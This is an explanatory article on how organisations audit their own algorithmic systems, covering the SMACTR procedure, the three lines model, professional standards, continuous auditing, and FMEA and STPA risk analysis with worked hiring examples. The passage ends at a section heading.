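# How organisations audit their own algorithmic systems: methods, lessons from safety engineering, and evidence of effect

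## What is an internal audit of an algorithmic system?

An internal audit of an algorithmic system examines the system, and how an organisation built it, against stated standards. The organisation responsible for the system conducts or commissions the audit and receives the report first. Most of the methods come from finance, aviation and medical devices, where companies had long checked their own work before anyone tried to audit a machine-learning model.

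An algorithmic system includes a model, which is the software that turns inputs into a score or a prediction, along with the data, people and workplace around it. In a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, the model learns from an employer's past hiring records to score each new application, a screen shows a recruiter the twenty highest scores, and the recruiter decides whom to call. The records, the screen and the recruiter are all part of the system, because a fault in any of them can keep a good applicant from getting an interview. If the recruiter never scrolls past the twentieth name, a small error in the score can lead to a rejection. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a report by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four British regulators work together, treats the algorithm as one part of a "decision architecture" that may include human review. The risks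 also depend on the setting. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that the same image-recognition algorithm carries very different risks when it looks for cats and when it looks for tumours.

The engineering association IEEE (2008), in its standard for software reviews, defined an audit as an independent check of whether software, and the way a team develops it, follows the rules that apply, from regulations to a project's own plans. IEEE has listed the standard as inactive since November 2019, but Raji and colleagues adopted the definition for their own audit procedure, SMACTR. The standard does not specify when an organisation should audit or what it should do with the results. Raji and colleagues add a plan for fixing what the auditors find, but they also do not say which systems should be audited.

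In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) count an assessment as independent if the assessors are separate enough from the team that engineered the system, even when both work for the same employer. To be an audit, the assessment must also have a concrete target, a stated expectation to judge it against, and the aim of holding someone accountable. A fairness study of a model that researchers trained purely for the study would not qualify.

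The stated expectation is often the weak part of an audit. Many organisations have only their own published AI principles to audit against, and Raji and colleagues accept these as a stopgap while acknowledging that critics find them vague. The DRCF goes further, saying that without commonly agreed standards an audit can give advice but not assurance. Assurance is a statement, backed by evidence, that a system or a control (any step someone takes to manage a risk) works as claimed. For example, an auditor cannot give assurance about a ranking tool whose only standard is "be fair".

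### Measuring errors and fairness

Auditors therefore need measures, and three of them come up constantly. A false positive is a case that the system wrongly picks out, such as an unsuitable applicant on the shortlist. A false negative is a case that it wrongly passes over: a suitable applicant who never gets the call. Auditors usually convert both into rates, the share of unsuitable people whom the tool shortlists and the share of suitable people whom it misses, and compare the rates between groups. Demographic parity ignores suitability altogether. It holds when the tool shortlists the same share of each group:

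P(shortlisted | group A) = P(shortlisted | group B)

The same tool can meet one of these measures and fail another. Suppose 200 people apply from each of two groups, with 100 suitable applicants in group A and 50 in group B. The tool shortlists 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones in each group, so its error rates are the same for both. But it shortlists 100 people from group A (80 + 20) and only 70 from group B (40 + 30), or 50% against 35%. It therefore fails demographic parity and also the looser four-fifths rule from American employment practice, under which the lower selection rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. Here it is 70%. Birhane and colleagues cite the four-fifths rule as an example of a precise audit standard.

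Choosing a measure and deciding which kind of error is worse are value judgements, and Raji and colleagues want the organisation to make them openly. They give the harder example of a tool that screens reports of child abuse. False positives overwhelm the staff and may separate families that could have recovered, while a false negative may leave a child injured or dead. The stakes are lower in hiring, but errors are harder to count because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done in the job.

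### Testing, validation and impact assessment

Several other activities resemble auditing and often feed into it. The most similar is routine quality testing, in which engineers check that the ranking tool runs, gives the same application the same score twice, and reaches its accuracy target. They don't question the target itself. A system can pass every reliability test and still fail the organisation's ethical standards. Raji and colleagues compare this to a power plant that produces electricity without interruption while polluting its surroundings. An audit can be part of the same workflow as quality testing, but the auditor judges the product against a different goal.

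Validation means testing whether a model performs as expected for its intended use. Where possible, the testing is done by people other than the model's developers. For the ranking tool, a validator would check whether high scores go to people who later do well, and whether this holds for the kinds of job where the employer plans to use the tool. Banks have developed this idea furthest, under the name "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts with the standing to bring about changes. An auditor checks whether anyone validated the model, whether the validation was done well, and whether the organisation acted on it.

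An impact assessment is a forecast of how a system might affect people's lives, for better or worse, including their health, communities and rights, and of how severe the harms could be in the setting where it is used. Assessors can make it before there is anything to test. Raji and colleagues make a social impact assessment one of the first documents of an audit, where it helps the auditors decide what to look for. The assessment alone does not establish whether the finished system meets a standard.

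### The three lines model

Inside a large organisation, many people already have some duty to watch for risk, and the usual scheme for sorting out their duties is the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA, the professional body that maintains the model, divides the work by role:

- The first line makes the product or delivers the service, and owns the risks that come with it. For the ranking tool this is the product team and its managers.
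- The second line supplies expertise, monitors the first line and challenges it. Compliance, security and quality assurance usually sit here, and so would a team that writes the company's fairness rules.
- The third line is the internal audit function, a standing unit that checks whether the other two are managing risk properly and reports to the board.

The IIA protects the third line's independence by having the board hire and fire the head of internal audit, approve the audit plan and its budget, and meet the head without management present. Auditors have free access to people, resources and data. They make no management decisions and do not give assurance on any activity they run or have recently run. The IIA regards second-line work as part of management and "never fully independent" of it, even where a chief risk officer reports directly to the board.

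The three lines model grew out of practice more than theory. According to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a blog post by the risk software vendor Protecht, Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms had already adopted "three lines of defence"; the IIA popularised the model internationally in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. Schuett (2023) reports in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that most listed companies now use the model, though it has critics. Not every company stops at three lines. *Unpicking the three lines*, by the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes Unilever's local audit teams as the third line and its corporate audit department as a fourth.

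On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced its earlier paper with a new statement. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure unchanged, with more discussion of coordination and overlapping duties. Protecht suspects the IIA of extending internal audit into work that risk teams commonly do, and doubts that safeguards can resolve every concern about auditors reviewing their own work. On its *Statements of Position* page, the IIA accepts that a head of internal audit may take on second-line duties if safeguards are in place, and that not every organisation has to have an internal audit function. A small firm that sells a ranking tool may well have no third line.

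### Two senses of "internal audit"

The phrase "internal audit" has two meanings. In corporate governance, it refers to the third line, a designated unit that assesses risk management and reports to the board. Much of the writing on AI uses it for any audit that insiders carry out. Raji and colleagues use this looser sense, describing a dedicated team of employees who examine one product during its development and can advise the company to abandon it. Schuett's article keeps so strictly to the governance sense that its review of earlier work on internal audit and AI leaves out Raji and colleagues.

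An ethics or safety team that reviews the ranking tool asks whether the tool shortlists men and women at similar rates, where the training records came from, and who approved the design. Internal auditors ask whether the company has a rule requiring such a review before every launch, whether staff follow it, and whether anybody has the authority to stop a launch that fails. In the three lines model, the ethics team would normally belong to the second line, so even a careful and honest review by that team may not be the kind of independent check a board is supposed to rely on.

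In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that an internal audit function should work at three levels: the behaviour of the model, the technical and organisational systems around it (access controls, monitoring, incident response), and the governance of release decisions. With enough technical skill, such a function could both test a product directly and check whether others had tested it.

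Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has a contract with the organisation under audit. By this definition, an accounting firm that a platform hires to carry out its mandatory audit under the EU's Digital Services Act is internal. Schuett would call the same firm external because it is not part of the company. Both definitions are useful, because the organisation may be choosing and paying an auditor under contract, and an auditor on its staff has to work with the people being audited. The plainest convention is to use "internal audit" for any examination done by or for the responsible organisation and reported first to it, "internal audit function" for the third line, and "external audit" for an examination by people outside the organisation, with or without its cooperation.

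### Why companies began to look inside

Outsiders made the case for auditing algorithms, and the limits on what they could do became an argument for internal audits. In the best-known example, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

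*Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini, found that the three audited companies, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, had all released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the original audit, still had much higher error rates on such faces. The comparison gives reason to suspect that the audit caused the improvement, but does not prove it. In either case, the companies made the improvements after the products were already on sale.

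Outside auditors are limited by access as well as timing. Buolamwini and Gebru could only submit photographs and read the results. Raji and colleagues observe that outsiders in that position cannot inspect the training data or earlier versions of the model, which companies often protect as trade secrets. They can therefore show that a system fails a group of people without being able to show why. Outsiders have become inventive about this. In 2021, for example, the *Wall Street Journal* used 100 automated accounts to watch TikTok and learn what its algorithm would recommend to them. But *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports that the vast majority of outside studies of platforms still infer behaviour from outputs. That audit drew on part of the social network's code, but it still left questions that an engineer or an undisclosed settings file might have answered.

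Internal auditors can read the code, trace the data, and interview the engineers and the people who chose a threshold. They can do this before launch, while the organisation can still change the design. Raji and colleagues describe the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they consider these qualities desirable.

Access doesn't help an auditor who only reads the paperwork. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), on audits of social media platforms, contrasts reviewing documents and code, which verifies what a system is supposed to do, with running simulated users on the live service, which reveals what it does. The paper is comparing hired auditing firms with outside researchers, but an internal team could also rely too heavily on documents. A team that collects design documents for the ranking tool but never submits a test application knows less about some of the tool's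 behaviour than a persistent journalist might.

### The price of access

Internal auditors have more access than outsiders but less independence, because they share an employer, and so an interest, with the people whose work they examine. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that audits can turn into reputation management. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with AI in American government agencies, adds that even honest auditors inside an agency may have the same blind spots as the teams they review. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that outside stakeholders and the general public do not see internal audits as credible and independent.

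An outside auditor is not necessarily very independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks auditors by their degree of independence. Self-review ranks lowest, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, and then by a separate organisation that the audited company pays, which is how most third-party algorithmic audits work today. The highest rank goes to an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and has enforceable rights of access. An internal audit function that answers to the board is hard to place on this scale. It is outside management's reporting line, which an ethics team usually is not, but the company it audits pays its staff.

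An external audit can still be incomplete. New York City requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, but *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites studies in which such audits could satisfy the law while assessing bias incompletely. This allows "audit-washing", which means using a weak audit to vouch for a system.

Organisations can adjust the trade-off between access and independence but cannot eliminate it. Gomez and colleagues compare internal audit functions that are staffed by employees, outsourced entirely, or led by an internal head who brings in outside specialists. Outsourcing eases doubts about independence but exposes sensitive technical information to more people. To ease the trade-off further, Raji and colleagues suggest that the documents an internal audit produces can go to third parties for use in their own audits.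 Unless a regulator has the power to demand these documents, the company decides which ones to share.

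## How is an audit carried out from start to finish?

Raji and colleagues designed an audit procedure called SMACTR, named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is any document or record that the work produces. The auditors lead the work, with contributions from the product team, its managers and other staff.

The order of the stages is fixed in advance because, Raji and colleagues argue, people accept an unwelcome result more readily when it comes from a procedure they consider fair. Their evidence comes from tax surveys in several countries, which suggest that a fixed and vetted audit method is among the best ways to get companies to respect the result and pay in full. They offer no such evidence about engineering teams.

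The procedure is illustrated with an invented consulting firm, Company X, which builds AI systems to order. The firm's five principles are transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants a smile detector that triggers the camera in its photo booths. Another wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse, similar to tools that researchers have studied in real agencies.

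| Stage | Main documents | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements, statement of principles, ethical review, social impact assessment | Where to look for harm |
| Mapping | Stakeholder map, system overview, interview findings | Which risks to test first |
| Artifact collection | Checklist, model cards, datasheets | Whether the records are complete enough to continue |
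| Testing | Adversarial test results, risk chart | How serious each risk is |
| Reflection | Mitigation plan, design history file, summary report | Whether to launch, change or cancel the product |

### Scoping

The product team hands over a document describing what the client wants and confirms which principles the product must meet. The auditors look for similar products elsewhere in the firm or at competitors and learn what went wrong with them. They do little work on the system itself at this stage.

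They then write an ethical review, which covers whom the system is likely to affect and how. Developers often cannot see their own assumptions, so Raji and colleagues want independent experts and people from marginalised groups to take part. They also want an ethics board, like the ones that review medical research, to record its views on each proposed project. One of their techniques is to ask reviewers, after they reach a first judgement, whether they might come to regret it. The social impact assessment feeds into this review.

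The worst outcome for the photo booth is that the camera fails to respond to a customer, whereas for the child abuse tool it is a death or the needless break-up of a family. The auditors also have more to examine with the child abuse tool, because an agency could use it in many ways, some as different as sorting reports for a caseworker and closing reports without a visit.

### Mapping

Next, the auditors find out who built the product and how. They list everyone involved and what each person contributed, so that the company can later trace a decision to whoever made it. They chart the development process, work out how the models fit together if there are several, and read any surviving records from earlier versions.

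The auditors also interview the engineers. Raji and colleagues base this step on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that decisions in a complex system can each be correct in their own narrow context and still contribute to a failure when they interact. For example, the person who chose the dataset may never have spoken to the person who designed the screen. Interviewers also listen for what the team's metrics leave out.

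During this stage the team starts an FMEA, a part-by-part list of possible failures, and uses it to decide what to test first. For the photo booth, the list includes customers who do not smile in the expected way: some autistic people, people from cultures with different norms about smiling, and people who want a serious picture. The auditors can see without running the model that the booth would exclude these customers by design. For the child abuse tool, both kinds of error immediately threaten the safety principle.

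### Artifact collection

The auditors now draw up a checklist of every document that the development process should have produced, and check that each one exists. Often some are missing or spread across teams. In some cases the auditors can require the product team to write the missing documents, or can write them themselves. It is questionable for auditors to write them, because they then rely on their own work as evidence. A reason reconstructed months later is also weaker evidence than one an engineer wrote down at the time.

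The most important documents are model cards and datasheets. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes how a model was built, what it is for, what data its makers evaluated it on, and how it behaves for different groups of people. A datasheet records how a dataset's makers collected the data, whether the collection had an ethical review, and whether the data relate to people. Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet giving its test results and recommended uses.

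An auditor can check the claims in both the model card and the datasheet. If the intended use on the card differs from the one in the client's requirements, the product already has a problem. The photo booth's model card warns against treating a smile as a sign of real happiness. Its datasheet describes CelebA, the collection of face photographs used to build the detector. The gender labels are fairly balanced, at 58.1% female and 42% male, but 77.8% of the people are 45 or younger, so the auditors have good reason to test the booth on older faces.

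Raji and colleagues fill in neither document for the child abuse tool. A datasheet for it would probably have to state that an agency's records cover only families that somebody reported.

### Testing

Auditors do most of the hands-on testing at this stage, and they use the FMEA to decide where to start. The main method is adversarial testing, in which auditors choose inputs that they expect to make the system fail. They look for rare but severe failures and for groups of people whom the system treats badly.

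For the smile detector, the auditors might alter photographs to try to confuse it, for example by changing one feature of a face and checking whether the camera still takes a picture. For the child abuse tool, they would run a range of case profiles through it, varying details that tend to go with race or poverty. If the score changes, the model may have learned a biased association.

The auditors then rate each risk as high, mid or low on a chart that combines its likelihood with its severity. They take severity from the earlier stages. Raji and colleagues estimate likelihood from the failures that occur during adversarial testing. This is a weak point, because testers choose inputs to provoke failures, and the rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

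In the example, whose products and results are invented, both products put privacy at risk because one handles data about children and the other analyses faces. The smile detector also performs worse for groups that are rare in its training data, which threatens the fairness principle.

### Reflection

In the last stage, the auditors compare the test results with the principles from the scoping stage. They and the engineers write a mitigation plan that lists the most important failures the engineers can fix. The auditors collect the records into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, and condense it into a summary report. Leadership can then use the plan and the report to decide whether to launch the system.

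The photo booth needs several changes. The engineers could retrain the model with more pictures of the groups it handles badly. Without changing the model, they could also keep the automatic trigger off until a customer turns it on, and have the booth explain how it stores photographs. Company X could agree to treat a smile as a popular pose and draw no conclusions about feelings. Raji and colleagues think Company X could confidently approve the product once these conditions are met.

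Raji and colleagues expect the child abuse project to stall and perhaps be cancelled. The photo booth can go ahead because its remaining failures are mild, the engineers know how to reduce them, and a customer who dislikes the feature can leave it off. Families cannot opt out of the screening tool, and if the agency raises the score at which the tool flags a family, it will wrongly flag fewer families but miss more children in danger. They therefore want further inquiry into whether the use is ethical in the first place and whether the team can carry out its own mitigation plan, since good test results alone would not settle either question.

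### What SMACTR leaves open

SMACTR starts after a company has decided which system to audit. Raji and colleagues call that choice equally important but leave it to the judgement of each industry and organisation, so a company could follow every step and never audit its most dangerous product. They also allow a lighter version where less scrutiny is needed.

Raji and colleagues also give no threshold for acceptable performance. Suppose the smile detector misses 5% of smiles from younger customers and 8% from older ones. The engineers will want to know whether a gap of three percentage points is small enough to launch. Raji and colleagues raise this problem, and note that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk. They suggest that people working on AI ethics could develop similar standards, but do not propose one.

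The third gap is that the paper describes the procedure as "validated" but reports no trial on a real product. A fuller worked example, published alongside the paper, covers only the photo booth and leaves out the experimental results, the interview transcripts and the final report. The example is useful as a set of templates, but it does not show that auditors who use SMACTR find problems they would otherwise have missed.

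The procedure also depends on cooperation. *A Code-Level Audit of X* points out that SMACTR assumes access to engineers, design documents and risk processes. Without that access, its auditors produced an inventory of dead ends instead of the maps and records that SMACTR would have produced. Internal auditors might end up with something similar if their colleagues don't respond to their requests.

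### What professional frameworks tell auditors to check

Other bodies have published frameworks for auditors, and these deal more with the organisation around a product than with the product itself.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) comes closest to SMACTR in practical detail. It sets out 31 practices under the headings of governance, data, performance and monitoring, each with questions and audit procedures. To audit monitoring, for example, auditors collect and review the plans and records, and interview the people responsible.

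One of the practices concerns drift. Data drift occurs when the data entering a system no longer resemble its training data, as could happen if the photo booths moved from shopping centres to retirement homes. Model drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the predictions. An auditor checks whether the agency has set an acceptable range for each, whether it based that range on a risk assessment, and whether it can detect when the system leaves the range.

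GAO drew its practices from a forum of 23 experts, 34 interviews and 68 publications. It included only practices supported by at least two independent sources, so the list reflects expert agreement rather than proof that the practices work. Like SMACTR, it sets no level of acceptable performance. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) still names it among the key documents governing the agency's own use of AI. In the same strategy, GAO gives its own data and infrastructure the lowest of three maturity grades.

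ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers an organisation's management system for AI, meaning its policies, roles and processes. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) adopts the text unchanged, and the British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, keeps the same requirements. The standard requires internal audits at planned intervals. Auditors check whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own rules, and whether staff follow it in practice. The standard also lists 38 reference controls, such as recording where data came from and keeping event logs. An organisation may leave some out, but it must justify each omission in writing, and the auditor can then challenge that justification.

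ISO/IEC 42001 goes further than SMACTR on thresholds, because it requires an organisation to define criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The organisation chooses those criteria itself, so a photo booth company that set a very lenient limit, documented it and kept to it could in principle pass. The standard is stricter about faults found in an audit. The organisation must correct the fault and evaluate whether it needs to remove the cause, which includes looking for the same fault elsewhere, and then review whether the correction worked. Audit results go to the relevant managers and to top management, whereas under the three lines model internal audit reports to the board.

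The IIA (2024) wrote its *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* for internal auditors and last updated it in September 2024, adding material on generative AI. Its scope is the broadest of the three. Auditors assess the organisation's AI strategy and governance, identify risks across the organisation, and evaluate controls over data, algorithms and cybersecurity. They aim for "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee. The framework includes a starter checklist for each organisation to adapt.

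It also encourages auditors to help management develop AI policies, although they may later have to audit those same policies.

The IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* add four questionnaires, which IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* describes as a recent addition. One helps the board's audit committee judge whether the internal audit plan covers AI properly. This partly fills SMACTR's first gap, because the committee, which sits above the auditors, then asks what they have chosen not to examine.

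Companies can build on the audits they already carry out on their information systems. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) takes this approach, unlike SMACTR. It starts with the three phases used by ISACA, an association for IT auditors (planning, fieldwork and reporting), and adapts them to machine learning. ISACA has since added guidance on AI to its own framework, in a new edition that also covers continuous assurance, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *ISACA Revamps IT Audit Framework*.

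### Auditing software that keeps changing

SMACTR describes a single audit before launch, and its test results apply to the version tested. Many teams now release a new version every week. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that fast, iterative development is hard to audit, and that machine-learning models make it harder because their parts are entangled. A change to one input can alter how the model uses all the others. An engineer who adds photographs of older people to fix one problem cannot assume that the earlier results for everyone else still hold.

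Repeating all five stages every week would be impractical, so the usual approach is to repeat the full audit at set intervals, define certain changes that trigger an earlier one, and run automatic checks in between.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a new risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes "are proposed or occur". *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists more specific triggers, including model updates, retraining, a change in where or how the system runs, a change to a safeguard, a failure in service, and the discovery of a new method of attack. After a fix, the auditors should repeat the test that exposed the problem.

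Such a list can still be too sensitive, since almost every weekly release updates the model in some way. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that government agencies should react only to "material" changes, which significantly affect the outcomes, the reasoning or the people concerned. Its example is a model that relied heavily on a person's work history but relies on medical evidence after retraining. After a material change, the agency would have to update its records, give notice and explain the expected effect. Requiring the full process for every small adjustment would prevent the technology from changing.

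The EU's AI Act draws a comparable line. A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system triggers a new conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists kinds of change that may matter here, including some that an engineer could regard as routine maintenance, such as relabelling data or using a new data-cleaning process. The Act treats changes to a continuously learning system differently if the provider determined them in advance.

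*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds no consensus yet on how much an AI system must change before it needs certifying again, whereas financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it matters. It recommends that every certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and define what would count as a material change. Claims can then expire at different speeds. A conclusion about user behaviour may need constant automatic monitoring, while one about a part of the company that changes more slowly can wait for the next scheduled audit.

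A change can trigger a new audit only if someone notices it. Companies that rent a model may not notice, because the provider can change it without any action on their part. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) recommends that they use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and record which model answered each request. A notice that the provider is retiring a model, or a change in the fingerprint that identifies the model's configuration, should start a new audit and not just go to the IT department. The company should also keep the exact instructions and scoring rules it used in its tests. Otherwise it can't tell whether a different result comes from a change in the model or a change in how it was measured.

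Between full audits, a company can run a fixed set of tests on every release. *AuditMAI* (2024) proposes an infrastructure for this that would collect most of the evidence automatically, so people would gather or test only limited data by hand. How often to check depends on what the system is used for. GAO contrasts software that recognises objects, whose appearance rarely changes, with software that detects phishing, where criminals adapt to evade it.

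Automatic checks need to compare each release with the audited version as well as with the last one. Suppose the photo booth company blocks any release that raises the share of missed smiles among older customers by more than one percentage point over the previous week. If the share rises by 0.3 points a week, no release breaks the rule, but after ten weeks the share is three points higher than in the version the auditors approved.

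Even then, the checks only rerun tests that somebody has already written. If Happy-Go-Lucky starts selling its smile data to advertisers as a measure of happiness, the code may not change, and every test will still pass, but the ethical review and the model card would be out of date. To catch such a change, the auditors have to track the business as well as the software. Gomez and colleagues describe audit functions that continuously revise their plans as new risks appear, but they consider this feasible mainly for well-resourced teams that already monitor risk closely.

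## How do auditors work out what could go wrong?

Before auditors can test a system, they have to decide which failures to look for. Two methods from safety engineering can help. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts break a product or process into parts and work out how each part could fail. Engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s, and it is part of SMACTR. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which was developed this century, analysts start from the harm and work out how the people and machines that should prevent it could let it happen, even if every part works as designed.

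### FMEA in seven steps

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out FMEA as follows:

1. List the functions of the product, or the steps of the process.
2. For each one, list the failure modes, meaning the specific ways in which it can go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how often the failure is likely to occur, from 1 to 10.
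5. List the controls that could reveal the failure and score detection from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores.
7. Recommend actions, starting with the failures that have the highest product.

The product is the risk priority number, or RPN:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The risk priority number runs from 1 to 1,000. On the usual scale, a high detection score means that the failure is hard to catch, so all three scores rise with the danger. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* instead describes the detection scale as running from least to most likely to be detected, and anyone who followed that literally would give the highest scores to the failures that are easiest to notice. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, avoid this problem by calling the score "lack of detectability".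 An auditor who borrows a template should check which way its detection scale runs.

The team also has to agree on what each score means. Mercolli and colleagues take their definitions from a task group of American medical physicists. On that scale, an occurrence score of 1 means that the failure happens less than 0.01% of the time, and a 10 means more than 5%. These limits suit a radiotherapy clinic but would not suit the tool that ranks job applicants, which in the earlier example missed 20% of the suitable people. Missing a suitable person would already score 10, so the score could not rise if the tool got worse.

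An FMEA for the ranking tool might contain these four rows, with invented scores:

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the application | Software drops dates in an unfamiliar format | An experienced applicant seems to have no experience | 6 | 5 | 7 | 210 |
| Score the applicant | Model marks people down for career breaks | Suitable parents and carers rank too low | 8 | 6 | 8 | 384 |
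| Score the applicant | A faulty rule rejects everyone who asks for a disability adjustment | The employer shuts out a whole group | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Show the top twenty | The screen updates several hours late | Recruiters call some people later than they should | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |

The team would start with the career breaks. Recruiters in past years turned these applicants down, and the model learned from those records to rank them low. Hardly anyone would notice in daily use, because low-ranked applicants never appear on the screen. If the team added a monthly comparison of scores for people with and without career breaks, the failure would be easier to catch, so its detection score might fall from 8 to 3 and its RPN from 384 to 144. But the applicants would be no better off until someone acted on the comparison.

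The scores also depend on how much the team knows. Mercolli and colleagues analysed a hospital process in which an AI model analyses a scan and a physician interprets the output. They assumed they had no information about how well the model copes with unusual inputs, so they had to assume the worst. An unstable model got 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, the highest score in their analysis, while a hardware failure got 5. They therefore want suppliers to share their own risk evaluations. This information could lower the 240 without any change to the model.

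### Why the multiplied score misleads

Going by the numbers in the table, the employer should fix the slow screen (64) before the rule that rejects disabled applicants (60). Few people would agree with that order, which results from a flaw in how the numbers are calculated.

The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, conclude that multiplying such scores is mathematically invalid. The resulting ranking does not measure risk, because it can depend on the number chosen for the top category. If the employer had scored its worst category of severity as 12 instead of 10, the failures and the order of the categories would be the same, but the faulty rule would score 12 × 2 × 3 = 72 and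 overtake the slow screen.

Multiplying the scores would make sense if they were real quantities, such as a probability and an amount of harm, but they are far from that. On the medical physicists' scale, a failure with an occurrence score of 10 happens at least 500 times as often as one with a score of 1 but gets only ten times the weight.

Shebl and colleagues list further oddities, drawing on earlier work by the engineer John Bowles. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as RPNs, and 24 different combinations of scores produce an RPN of 60. The effect of a single point also varies. Failures scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8, with severity first, both have an RPN of 192, but one more point of severity adds 64 to the RPN of the milder failure and only 24 to that of the more severe one.

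The same thing happened in a real FMEA of lung cancer radiotherapy at a British hospital, described in Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*. Treating the wrong patient scored 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and did not make the top ten. The highest score, 400, was for unnecessarily coaching patients in how to breathe during a scan, which can enlarge the area that the machine irradiates.

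As a simple alternative, Gilmore and Rowbottom subtracted one from each score and wrote the three digits side by side, with severity first, so that 10, 2 and 2 became 911. Sorted this way, treating the wrong patient came joint third. In the hiring example, the faulty rule becomes 912 and the slow screen 333, which is the order most people would want. The code is biased towards severity, because any failure in the top severity category outranks every failure in the next, however common the less severe one is. In the radiotherapy list, treating the wrong patient ranks above a member of staff overriding a failed dose check, even though the override had a severity of 9 and was more likely, and no later step would detect it. Readers can still see the three separate judgements in the code.

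### STPA in four steps

Nancy Leveson developed STPA with John Thomas because methods that look for broken parts had trouble with software. Software can do exactly what its designers specified and still contribute to an accident. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, follow the four steps in Leveson and Thomas's handbook:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss is damage to anything that the people involved value, such as a life, money or privacy. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss. The analysts also draw a boundary around the parts that somebody in the organisation can control.
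2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what directs whom (the control actions) and what information comes back (the feedback).
3. Work out when each control action would be unsafe. It can be unsafe to leave it out, to take it at all or take it wrongly, to take it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Write loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about. Perhaps some feedback is missing, or the person in control has a false picture of what is going on.

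The analysts then turn the scenarios into safety requirements.

For the ranking tool, one loss is that a suitable applicant never gets a fair chance. The hazard is that the tool keeps excluding the same kind of suitable applicant while the employer has no way to find out. In the control structure, a data team controls the model by retraining it every few months. The model controls which names the recruiter sees, and the recruiter decides whom to call. The data team gets its feedback from hiring records.

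For example, not retraining the model could be unsafe if the jobs have changed. Retraining too early could be unsafe if nobody yet knows how the latest recruits are performing. Retraining on records that treat everyone who was not hired as unsuitable would also be unsafe, because the people ranked below twentieth place missed out only because no recruiter saw them. The retrained model would learn that applicants like these don't get jobs and rank the next ones lower still, so the next set of records would match the model's rankings even more closely.

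No part has failed. The software reads the applications correctly, the model predicts the records accurately, the screen shows the right twenty names, and the recruiter chooses sensibly among them. Auditors who checked these functions one by one in an FMEA would find nothing wrong, and the accuracy figure might even improve with each round.

In the loss scenario, the data team takes "not hired" to mean "considered and turned down", and no feedback corrects the mistake. One requirement would be to record which applications a recruiter opened and stop counting unopened ones as rejections. Another would be to add to each list a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model ranked lower, so that the employer learns something about them.

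A good FMEA team could find the same loop if it treated retraining as a separate step and asked what the records mean, but FMEA doesn't prompt the team to do either. STPA, however, produces no scores, so the employer must decide whether this loop is more urgent than the marking down of career breaks.

Mercolli and colleagues use a fault tree, which works backwards from a bad outcome to its possible causes, to fill part of the gap between the two methods. The tree has an "and" gate where two things must both go wrong and an "or" gate where either is enough. For example, the ranking tool loses a suitable applicant only if the model scores the person too low and nobody looks below twentieth place. A recruiter who regularly checked a few lower names would therefore prevent some of these losses, whatever caused the low scores.

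### What AI practitioners made of the two methods

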